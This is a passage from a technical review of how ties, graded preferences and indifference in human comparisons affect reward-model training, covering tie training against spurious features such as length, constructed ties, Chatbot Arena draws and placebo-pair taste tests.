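Even one person's ratings can be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases where an annotator scored the same response to the same prompt differently. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt. The paper attributes 57% of these inconsistencies to content that gave people no basis for a stable preference. Because the paper selected cases where the scores differed, its examples show how large such errors can be,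 not how common they are. The true gap between identical responses is zero, and anyone who saw them side by side would presumably call a tie.

### Inferring strength without asking

Developers may be able to learn how strong a preference is without asking for a grade. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so a slow answer can indicate near-indifference, but it can also result from a long text or a slow reader. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their order.

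Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3. The method ranks the faster choice first, the slower one second and a fixed score of zero last. Writing Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the two gaps, each the winner's score minus the loser's, the probability of this ranking is

[e^Δ₁ / (e^Δ₁ + e^Δ₂ + 1)] × [e^Δ₂ / (e^Δ₂ + 1)].

The ranking has a probability of 49% when the gaps are 2 and 1, but 22% when they are 1 and 2, so training favours a wider gap for the faster choice. The model learns which response won from the fixed zero. With only one choice in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

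On simulated data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as Bradley–Terry to reach the same accuracy. The team then tried three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four human annotations per pair, and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

- Agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry.
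- The annotators' own grades, "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which is within the range of chance (p = 0.41).
- Response time did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the extra questions on the form, including the one about strength, obscured the link between time and preference.

This is a poor result for grading, though a two-level grade is crude and most of the labels may have been the same. Agreement between annotators worked, but measuring it takes four annotators per pair. The experiment doesn't show whether a developer would do better to collect one label on each of four different pairs.

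ResponseRank discards ties, though they would fit naturally at the bottom of its ranking, next to the fixed zero. Kaufmann and colleagues mention that ties could serve as further evidence of small differences.

### What ties and grades cost

Decision analysts have an older way of asking how much better one option is than another, called the deck-of-cards method. A person sorts options into levels, with tied options in the same level, and puts blank cards between the levels, using more cards for a bigger difference. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (Grillo and Zappalà, 2026) turns the card counts into a threshold model like the one above and tests it on simulated decision makers.

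To measure how much ties reduce ranking accuracy, the researchers simulated a person who sorted ten options, three at a time, and tied any whose true values were close. They widened the definition of "close" from 0 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without ties, the better of their two methods placed 41.8% of options at exactly the right rank, and the other placed 35.4%. With the widest definition, these shares fell to 33.5% and 28.5%.

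Grillo and Zappalà describe this loss as moderate, but it is a fifth of the correct placements. It is unclear how much information the ties removed, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports that 37% of sessions contained a tie and that the average number of levels fell from 3 to 2.03, but with ties in only 37% of sessions the average couldn't have fallen below 2.26.

The loss of accuracy also depends on how the model treats ties. Its likelihood includes the gaps between levels but has no term for options at the same level, so it effectively drops ties. A model with a middle category would have learned that the tied options were close in value, and might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

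Card counts helped a little. Averaged over all the main simulations, the better method placed 21.2% of options correctly with them and 18.9% with only the order of the levels. Allowing 50 cards instead of 5 improved the ranking when the simulated person was perfectly precise, but when the person's errors grew in proportion to the scale, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. A finer scale therefore helps only if annotators can use it consistently.

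Grades also take time, though perhaps not much. Grillo and Zappalà cite research by Haidinger and colleagues (2026) that found that asking for the strength of a preference takes only marginally longer than asking for the preference alone. Ratings can be cheaper than comparisons when there are many responses, because five responses need five ratings but form ten pairs. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, requesting each comparison in both orders.

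## The case for using ties to teach what does not matter

A tie can also teach a reward model which features of a response to ignore. Suppose two answers to a medical question give the same correct advice, but one is twice as long, and an annotator finds neither better. The tie is evidence that the extra length did not make the answer better. When an annotator clearly prefers the longer of two answers, that is weaker evidence about length, because the annotator may have preferred its content.

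A spurious feature is a property that predicts human choices in the training data but doesn't make a response better. Length is the best-known example, and bold text and agreement with the user are others. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, trained a reward model on about 700,000 comparisons, and the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of them. A reward model can beat chance on such data just by counting words, and a language model trained against it will learn to write longer responses.

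In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy called tie training. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features and choose the winner of each pair by coin flip. On average, this has the same effect as the half-win loss, so training pulls the two scores together. If the responses differ only in length, the model can bring their scores together only by giving length less weight.

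### How length acquires weight

The theory behind tie training divides the features of a response into causal features, which determine its quality, and spurious features, which don't. It treats the score as a weighted sum of all the features and assumes that people's preferences depend only on the causal ones, so the ideal weight for every spurious feature is zero.

Take one feature of each kind, accuracy and length. For every clear pair, subtract the loser's accuracy and length from the winner's. Let a be the winner's average lead in accuracy, and let b be its average lead in length. Let ρ be the average product of the two leads, which is positive when the more accurate response tends to be longer. Choose units in which the average squared difference is 1 for both features. If reward gaps are small, the weights that fit an ordinary reward model best are

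weight on accuracy = 2(a − ρb) / (1 − ρ²)

weight on length = 2(b − ρa) / (1 − ρ²).

This is the two-feature case of the general solution that Moya and colleagues derive for DPO, where both weights are also divided by β. The table applies it to invented numbers.

| Winner's lead in accuracy (a) | Winner's lead in length (b) | ρ | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.40 |
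| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 |

The top row shows what Moya and colleagues call mean bias. Winners are longer on average, so length helps predict the winner and gains weight. The next row shows correlation leakage. Accurate responses tend to be longer, but winners are not longer than losers on average, so the best fit gives length a negative weight to offset part of the weight on accuracy.

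The bottom row is an exception because the two effects cancel. Winners are longer, but only by as much as their lead in accuracy predicts. This happens when annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge on accuracy alone, and the reward model can measure accuracy perfectly. In the paper's theorem, spurious weights are "generically" nonzero, which allows for such cases.

Real reward models probably don't meet those conditions. Annotators may like long answers for their own sake. The model may also be poor at detecting accuracy, in which case length partly substitutes for it. Stopping early also matters, because the first training step moves each weight in proportion to the winner's average lead in that feature, even if the effects would eventually cancel. Moya and colleagues simulated annotators who ignored spurious features. The weights on those features rose early in training, then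 drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the value the theory predicts.

### Why more clear pairs don't help

The formulas depend only on averages over the training distribution. More pairs from the same distribution make the estimates of those averages more precise, so the weight on length converges to the value in the table.

A spurious weight on length does little harm until the relationship between length and quality changes from what it was in training. For small gaps, the change in the model's average log-likelihood is about half the weight on length multiplied by the change in the winner's average lead in length. If long answers become worse than short ones, a positive weight on length counts against the better response.

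Moya and colleagues therefore split the loss in performance after such a change into two parts. One is estimation error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training pairs. The other comes from the difference between the training distribution and the new one, and more data from the training distribution does not reduce it.

### What ties add

An exact tie has no difference in accuracy, and the coin flip makes the winner's average lead in length zero. Ties therefore add nothing to a or b, but they do add curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. If two tied responses differ in length by d, the gap between their scores is wd, where w is the weight on length. The half-win loss on the pair is lowest at w = 0, where its curvature is d²/4. The weight on accuracy doesn't affect this gap, so the tie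 works like a penalty on the length weight alone. An ordinary penalty on all the weights would also shrink the weight on accuracy.

In the third row of the table, the length weight is 0.13 and the accuracy weight is 0.53. If ties make up a quarter of the training data and differ in length as much as clear pairs do, the length weight falls to 0.09 and the accuracy weight rises to 0.55. If the average squared difference in length is instead five times as large among ties as among clear pairs, the weights become 0.04 and 0.58. A model with accuracy as its only feature would give it a weight of 0.60, so ties bring both weights closer to where they should be. In a simulation with ten features, ties reduced the distance between the causal weights and their ideal values by about 80%.

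Moya and colleagues also give a general bound on how much spurious weight remains. If t is the share of ties in the data, and r is the average squared spurious difference among ties divided by that among clear pairs, the remaining fraction is at most

(1 − t) / (1 − t + tr).

| Share of ties | Remaining weight, r = 1 | Remaining weight, r = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 64% |
| 25% | 75% | 38% |
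| 50% | 50% | 17% |

A few ties make a large difference only if their responses contrast strongly. The simulations used r = 5, and the measured weights followed the formula closely.

The proof assumes that scores are linear in a fixed set of features, which isn't true of a neural network whose features change during training. It also assumes that reward gaps are small, because it replaces σ(Δ) with ½ + Δ/4. This approximation gives 75% instead of the true 73% at a gap of 1, but an impossible 125% at a gap of 3. With several spurious features, the theorem also needs a stability condition, which rules out sets of ties that strengthen the pull toward spurious features by more than their added curvature weakens it. The bound in the table also assumes that all spurious features vary equally and independently.

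Ties don't have to be exact. In another simulation, tied responses differed slightly in their causal features and much more in their spurious ones, but the spurious weights still fell nearly as the theory predicted.

### Tests on a neural network and on hotels

In the neural-network experiment, Moya and colleagues generated causal and spurious features for each item and mixed them with a fixed random network, so that the model would not see the two kinds separately. They trained a small reward model on the result and tested it on pairs in which the spurious correlation was reversed.

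When trained on clear pairs alone, the model picked the better item only about 25% of the time on this test, and its accuracy stayed near that level as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000. Guessing would score 50%, so the model was mostly following the spurious features. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% at 32,000 pairs, and it didn't fall on pairs where the old correlation still applied. With small training sets, the ties made little difference.

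In the language model experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, read descriptions of two hotels and recommended one. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details, such as building age, lobby size and number of employees, had a correlation of 0.99 with quality in training. For the ties, the team chose pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality. The two hotels differed greatly in the irrelevant details in "informative" ties, but only a little in "non-informative" ones. In both cases, the team added the ties to the full set of clear pairs at a rate of 30%.

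| Training data | Correlation kept | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

A small leftover weight on lobby size can explain why informative ties left the model more accurate with the correlation reversed than with it removed. When the correlation is reversed, that weight narrows the gap between the scores of a good hotel and a bad one without changing their order. When the correlation is removed, lobby size varies at random, which can put the worse hotel ahead.

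The models trained with ties also saw more data, but that probably doesn't explain the gains. Extra clear pairs didn't improve the neural network, and when the correlation was reversed, informative ties did 10 points better than the same number of non-informative ones.

### Choosing which ties to train on

If the contrast within a tie matters so much, a developer may need only a few well-chosen ties. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, work out how much each tie would help. They first train a model on clear pairs alone, and measure its reliance on spurious features by the average squared contribution of those features to the reward gap. For a small added weight on one tie, the predicted fall in reliance is proportional to

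(β / 2N) × tanh(m/2) × g·K⁻¹d.

Here N is the number of clear pairs, m is the model's current reward gap between the tied responses, and d is the difference in their spurious features. The vector g is the direction in which reliance rises fastest. K is the curvature of the loss in spurious directions after the causal weights readjust.

The factor tanh(m/2) is twice the slope of the half-win loss, so the model learns nothing from a tie if it already scores the two responses equally. The last factor measures whether the tie pushes the weights in a useful direction. It can have the opposite sign to the gap, and training on the tie then makes the model rely more on spurious features.

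Calculating g and K takes a lot of computation, and g also requires knowing which features are spurious. A simpler rule is to choose the ties with the largest absolute gap, which requires only scoring the responses. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that this is the best rule on average among those that use only the gaps, if the spurious differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as in the clear pairs.

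They tested it on a new version of the hotel task and on a task with emojis. In the emoji task, the safer response was always preferred, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. To make a tie, the team paired a safe response with a copy of itself without the emojis. With 500 ties chosen by the largest gap, accuracy under the reversed correlation was 92.1% on hotels and 68.4% on emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 ties chosen at random. On hotels, 300 selected ties beat 750 random ones.

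The rule could backfire on ties that people record. The experimental ties were equal or nearly equal by design, so a large gap meant the model was wrong. But if an annotator overlooks a false date and declares a tie, a reward model that detects the error will also give the pair a large gap. The rule would then select the mislabeled pair and train the model to ignore the error.

### Ties borrowed from other prompts

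Liu, Xiong and colleagues avoid judging quality by using responses written for other prompts. Two answers about running shoes are equally useless as replies to a question about tax, however long or well formatted they are, so RRM labels the pair a tie. It also creates pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response to the wrong one. The team discarded most of the examples that an ordinary reward model already handled well, which left 2.4 million training pairs.

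The method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although the score on reasoning tasks fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team then used each reward model to choose training pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average response became about 29% shorter.

Most of that gain remained without the tied pairs. The win rate was still 51.7%, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was slightly higher than with ties (8.44 against 8.31). The new clear pairs probably produced most of the gain. In some of them, a response that lost on its own prompt beats one that won on a different prompt, which weakens the link between style and winning.

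Crome, a later method from Google DeepMind, provides better evidence for ties. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to make them better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained on these as clear pairs. They also attached pairs of responses to unrelated questions, labelled these pairs as ties and trained on them with the half-win loss. The table gives RewardBench scores for Bradley–Terry reward models. All three methods started from the same preference data.

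| Base model | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7% | 78.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 65.5% | 67.0% | 72.5% |

Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version without ties, and every version with ties did better. Ties from unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which tests whether a reward model handles changes that preserve meaning, the best ties came from rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content. Simple paraphrasing can accidentally change an answer's quality, a risk that applies to any constructed tie.

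### Ties hidden among clear pairs

Some pairs with a recorded winner are really ties. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, train language models to recall facts from documents. In each pair, a reference answer is the winner and the model's own answer is the loser, but on one dataset about two thirds of the losing answers were factually correct. These correct answers differed from the reference only in style, and ordinary DPO taught the model to avoid them.

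Yamamoto and Kawahara use another language model to find the pairs that differ only in style, then reverse their labels. If p is the share of pairs that differ factually, each reversed pair gets a weight of p/(1 − p). With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, the weight is 2/3, and the net push toward the reference style is 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. Random labels on the style-only pairs would have weakened the preference for that style without removing it.

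On QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 56.2% before preference training to 59.2% at the best checkpoint. Ordinary DPO reached 56.5% at best. Dropping the style-only pairs was no better than leaving them in, gaining at most 0.6 points in any of nine settings. Three runs of the full method averaged 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result was clearer on AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer plays for. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 98.2%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 73.8%, but these figures come from a single run.

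The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. It also does not remove correlation leakage. Coin-flip labels don't require a uniform difference in style, but Yamamoto and Kawahara didn't test them, so it is unclear which approach works better. The task also differs from learning human preferences because the reference answers all follow one template, which makes the style difference unusually consistent.

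### Who decides that two responses are equal?

Tie training needs someone to decide that two responses are equally good, and that judge may be swayed by the same spurious features. Suppose a judge feels that an extra 100 words make up for a small mistake. Many of the judge's ties will then pair a longer answer containing a mistake with a shorter, correct one, and training on those ties will teach the reward model that extra length makes up for mistakes.

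Moya and colleagues suggest several ways to construct ties without relying on such judgements. If a developer knows the spurious feature, they can change it directly, as with the emojis. If they only suspect certain features, such as length and formatting, they can vary each one while preserving the content. Pairs borrowed from other prompts work even when nobody knows what the spurious features are. The paper acknowledges that constructing reliable ties at scale remains an open problem.

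Ties checked by experts can also correct for hasty judgments by other annotators. If those annotators choose winners in a few seconds and are swayed by length, adding a smaller set of expert-checked ties will reduce the reward model's weight on length. Any feature that also misleads the experts will keep its weight.

### Ties or slight preferences

When two responses are nearly equal, the researchers who proposed tie training prefer a coin flip to examining the responses closely and training on whichever is slightly better. The benefit comes from breaking the link between a spurious feature, such as length, and winning. A coin flip breaks it completely, whereas the winners of slight preferences will still tend to be a little longer if length is correlated with quality. A slight preference does carry some information about what makes a response good, but this advantage disappears as the two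 responses approach equal quality.

Nearly equal responses also take more work to judge, and judges are most likely to fall back on length or polish when comparing them. If that happens often, slight preferences will increase the spurious weight the reward model gives those features. This argument for ties is strongest when judges are unreliable. With a reliable judge and responses that differ modestly, slight preferences could both reduce the weight on length and teach the model about quality. No experiment has directly compared ties with slight preferences.

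Another option is to train on pairs built so that the better response is the shorter one. Each such pair lowers the weight on length by more than a tie does, but developers can build them only for features they can name and measure. Too many of these pairs will also push the weight below zero, so that the model penalizes length, whereas ties stop having an effect once the weight reaches zero.

### Would ordinary recorded ties work?

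None of these experiments used ties that people had recorded while comparing responses. A company that already collects such ties and drops them could put them back with almost no extra work, but the benefit may be small. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found a median tie rate of 11.4%. If tied responses differ in length as much as responses in clear pairs do, the formula for the remaining weight guarantees only about an 11% reduction in that weight.

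Recorded ties may also differ less in length than clear pairs. An annotator who likes long answers will usually choose the longer of two equally good responses instead of declaring a tie. Ties will then be rarest among the pairs that differ most in length, which are the pairs that would teach the model most. If the average squared difference in length among ties is half that among clear pairs, the guaranteed reduction falls to about 6%.

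The experiments that isolate the effect of ties are also small and artificial, with a one-billion-parameter model and a correlation of 0.99 between lobby size and quality. Moya and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody can cleanly separate causal from spurious features in real preference data, and they call tests on such data an important next step. One such test would be to train two reward models on a dataset with recorded ties, one with the ties and one without, and compare how much each model's scores change when an answer becomes longer but no better.

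## Whether a tie means equal quality

The half-win rule, the tie-aware likelihoods and tie training all pull the scores of tied responses together. That helps only if people who declare a tie value the two responses about equally. They may instead be confused, in a hurry or torn between different merits. People may also make the opposite error and name a winner when they value two responses equally. Food scientists have measured how often this happens by giving people two samples of the same product.

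### Preferences between identical samples

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, ran such tests with more than 2,000 consumers. When the samples were potato chips and the form had a single "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose it, whether it was listed first, second or third. The rest preferred one serving to the other. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans did.

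In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) tested chips, orange juice and cookies, and again most people reported a preference between identical samples. They treat these answers as a measure of the test's demand characteristics, the cues that lead people to answer as they think the tester expects. Asking which sample is better suggests that one of them is. False preferences were slightly less common when people rated each sample for liking, and least common on a six-point scale, which Kim and colleagues attribute to its smaller number of categories. A coarse scale makes ties between identical samples more likely, but it also hides real preferences, as the HelpSteer2 ratings showed.

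Some of these preferences may have been genuine, since two handfuls of chips always differ slightly. But probably less than half of the indifferent people chose the tie option. Forced choice identifies none of them, and ASTM's *E2263 12*, a standard for paired preference tests, accepts random picks. If 100 people compare identical samples, forced choice produces 100 meaningless winners, while a form with a tie option still produces about 70. The tie option therefore reduces noise only modestly. When people pick at random, the split is typically 5 percentage points away from even under forced choice, and about 4 points away if 30 people declare ties that count as half-wins.

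A tie can be decent evidence of equal quality even if most equal pairs don't tie. Suppose, for example, that a fifth of all pairs are equal in quality and tie 30% of the time, while the rest tie 5% of the time. Then 60% of the ties are equal pairs, compared with about 16% of the pairs with a recorded winner. But a developer who looks for equal pairs only among the ties will miss the 70% of them that have a recorded winner.

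Tie-aware likelihoods already allow one of two equal items to win. In Davidson's model, equal items tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), so a tie rate of 30% between identical samples gives ν = 0.43. In the Rao–Kupper model, the probability is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), so the same rate gives ν = 1.86. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) discusses a 2012 proposal by Ennis and Ennis to measure the expected share of preferences between identical samples separately for each kind of product. They call this share an identicality norm.

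The norm can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose 30% of people report no preference between identical drinks, and the rest split evenly. For two different drinks, 45% prefer one, 45% prefer the other and only 10% have no preference. The drinks are equally popular, but fewer people are undecided than if everyone were guessing, so the group probably contains people with opposite tastes. Christensen and colleagues warn that the test Ennis and Ennis suggested raises too many false alarms unless the norm comes from a very large sample.

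A developer could measure a similar norm for text using pairs constructed to be equal. The two texts in each pair would need the same content in different wording, because annotators would immediately notice identical texts.

### Indifference with money at stake

People on a tasting panel have little reason to report indifference accurately. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave people a financial reason to report it accurately. 138 people worked through 50 menus of two to four items. Each item was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total, and people could select as many items as they liked. One randomly chosen menu then determined their payment. Anyone who had selected everything on it received one of its items at random, so selecting everything was risky for people with a preference. Anyone who had selected only some of the items made a final choice, and received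 less cash if they switched to an item they hadn't selected.

When offered two items, people selected both 16% of the time. Gerasimou judged 100 of the participants to be reasonably consistent, and 83% of those were indifferent between the items in at least one pair. The average was more than three such pairs.

This is good evidence that people are sometimes truly indifferent and will say so when they can, but it isn't conclusive about any single tie. An indifferent person is no worse off naming one item, and a person who can't decide might also select both and leave the choice to chance. Selecting both items took 7.6 seconds on average and selecting one took 5.8, which could be a sign of hesitation, though ticking a second box also takes time. People also varied widely in how often they used the option. About 29% never selected every item on a menu, while at least one person did so on 45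 of the 50 menus.

### Easy prompts and well-matched models

Leaderboards usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally strong. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* argues that ties depend more on the prompt. Its three datasets contain 106,000 Chatbot Arena battles among 55 models, 24,000 battles between search systems, and 30,000 between models that read images. The team had GPT-4.1 rate the prompts from 3,000 of the text battles for difficulty and subjectivity, each on a scale from 0 to 5.

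Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the least subjective ones, which tend to have a single right answer. If draws normally make up 35% of results, a 37% increase brings them to 48%. At most other levels of difficulty and subjectivity, the draw rate was close to normal. The difference between the two models' ratings mattered even less. It noticeably reduced draws only in the tenth of battles with the widest differences, by 4% to 11%.

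The benefit of ignoring draws was also small in absolute terms. On the search battles, Elo ratings predicted 43.9% of outcomes correctly when they changed after draws and 45.0% when they didn't. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using less data.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports contrary evidence. Across pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, the tie rate tended to be higher when the margin separating the models was smaller (a correlation of −0.575), as a tie-aware likelihood predicts.

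The two papers may be counting different votes as ties. Chatbot Arena has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that "both are bad" made up 17.1% of the votes on pairs of unchanged models. Adding the median tie rate of 11.4% gives 28.5%, not far below the 30–40% in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, so that paper's draws probably include both kinds of vote. Whether two models both fail depends largely on how good the better one is, so including those votes would hide part of the link between ties and closely matched models. It might also explain why only the very easiest prompts had extra draws, since both models would fail more often on hard prompts.

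A reward model scores each answer given its prompt, so even if draws come mainly from easy prompts, that is not a reason to exclude them.

### Do people agree on which pairs are ties?

If ties come from equal quality, different people should declare them on the same pairs. They do when the judgement is mostly about correctness. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared the same 100 pairs of reasoning paths. They could choose one path as better, or call the two equally good or equally bad. Each annotator declared between 41 and 53 ties. All three gave the same label to 70 pairs and three different labels to five.

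Research ideas are harder to agree on. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators preferred opposite ideas in only 10% of comparisons, but they gave exactly the same answer in only 44%. In the other 46%, one annotator declared a tie and the other picked a winner. The sample was small, so the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 58%. But when so many ties are declared by only one of two annotators, whether a comparison is recorded as a tie depends heavily on who judges it.

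### Annotators with opposite preferences

Two responses can also tie because people want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several annotations per pair. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 11% and 15% of all pairs respectively, annotators had strong preferences on both sides.

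Three of the researchers then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset and recorded why people might have disagreed. A pair could have more than one cause. The table gives the main causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Different readings of a vague prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
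| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

These percentages are rough because they come from 50 pairs per dataset, and the three researchers agreed only moderately well about the causes. Still, the overall pattern is clear enough. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involved personal taste or an ambiguous prompt, so it would be a mistake to treat them all as annotator error.

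A single reward score per response can't represent such a split, because a gap near zero between two scores could mean that people are indifferent or that they have strong but opposing preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a mean and a variance for each response's reward. They tested how well each model could separate pairs that strongly divided people from other pairs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, which is still not far above guessing, while a Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458. The two models were equally accurate at picking winners.

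### What a label of 0.5 represents

The same label can therefore stand for several different situations, and it suits some much better than others.

| Situation | Example | How well a label of 0.5 fits |
|---|---|---|
| One person is indifferent | A user gets two correct answers to a sum and would be happy with either | Well |
| A group is evenly divided | Half prefer a 356-word answer about gold and silver necklaces, and half prefer a 53-word one | Correct for the vote, but hides strong feelings |
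| A person can't judge | A reader who doesn't know the mathematics compares a valid proof with a flawed one | Badly, since the true gap could be any size |
| The merits are incomparable | One critique of a poem is thorough but blunt, and the other is kind but vague | Badly, if people treat it as exact equality |

When a group is evenly divided, the label correctly predicts that a new annotator is equally likely to choose either response. The developer would still be wrong to treat the responses as interchangeable, because either necklace answer will disappoint half the users, whereas indifferent users would lose nothing. The language model might do better to ask how much detail the user wants.

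When a person calls a tie because they can't judge, the tie doesn't show how much the two options differ in quality. It is best to leave it out of the training data, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips that people could not compare.

A reported tie can reflect incomparability instead of indifference. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person with several priorities, each with its own ranking of the options. The priorities conflict if a runaway trolley can spare either the person's mother or 1,000 strangers, but none of them favours either option if the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. The person might report a tie in both cases, but is indifferent only between the sandwich and the bag.

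A small improvement to one option can show whether a tie means the options are equal. A £5 note inside the plastic bag would settle that choice. In the choice involving 1,000 strangers, raising the number to 1,001 would not settle it, even though everyone agrees that saving 1,001 is better than saving 1,000. In the coffee example, by contrast, the improvements in sugar were too small to notice.

No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. Suppose 90% of people prefer a copy of the blunt critique of the poem with the spelling corrected to the original, which implies a score gap of 2.2, but everyone declares a tie between the kind critique and either blunt version. If each of the three comparisons is equally common in the data, the half-win rule gives a gap of only 1.15 between the two blunt versions. Because of the ties, the reward model then predicts that only 76% of people will prefer the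 corrected copy, even though nobody found the two blunt versions hard to compare.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced answers can make a fully rational person look irrational. It calls the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start" because annotators generally can't declare two options incomparable. This criticism applies to most of the pipelines described so far, including those with a tie button, because marking a tie doesn't declare the options incomparable. The amount of harm is less certain, since it depends on how often ordinary chatbot responses are incomparable.

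Flanigan and Si estimated the harm with simulated people. When these people resolved their conflicts at random, through a bias, or by always putting one priority first, the learner's results got much worse on some measures and only slightly worse on others. Letting them report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed. It helped even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. But each priority concerned one known feature, which makes the problem easier than learning from comparisons between two pieces of free text.

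### Better ways to record a tie

One remedy is to let annotators mark every answer they consider reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call these answers a response set in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, which studies rating indeterminacy, where more than one rating of the same item is reasonable. A forced-choice vote of 60% for A and 40% for B could come from people who all have firm preferences, or from a group in which 20% are sure of A and the other 80% would accept either and flip a coin. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single answers reveal the underlying response sets only if the form has a separate option for each possible set.

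Their application is choosing a language model to stand in for human raters. In simulations, one rating per item on a form with all the necessary options worked as well as three per item on a form without them. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The usual forced-choice method selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. These results strongly support using richer forms in evaluation, but the experiments didn't train reward models. A response set containing both A and B also doesn't show whether the annotator was indifferent or torn.

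Separate buttons for "both are good" and "both are bad" can distinguish some of the reasons for a tie. They also record whether the responses are any good, which a comparison normally does not. "Both are bad" is still a poor substitute for a tie, because it means only that neither response meets the voter's standard, and one may be much worse than the other.

The standard also changes over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu followed 1.26 million votes on unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. Individual voters became harsher, so the trend didn't come only from new people joining. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner also stayed the same.

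In 14 pairs of models that met often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. A developer who merges "tie" and "both are bad" will therefore learn smaller gaps between models from the later votes. If the better model wins two thirds of the clear votes, 11% of all votes are ties, and both buttons count as half-wins, that increase would lower the gap from 0.50 to 0.45, although neither model had changed.

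The number of "no preference" options also affects how many people choose one. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions instead of one, the share of people choosing them rose from about 30% to as much as 60%, although people were comparing the same identical chips. A developer who redesigns the form should expect a different tie rate and estimate ν again, even if the responses are no closer in quality than before.

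A "cannot tell" button has the clearest use, because the developer can drop those answers or send the pair to an expert. But it relies on annotators recognizing when they can't judge a pair. An annotator who misses the flaw in a proof will confidently press "both are good".

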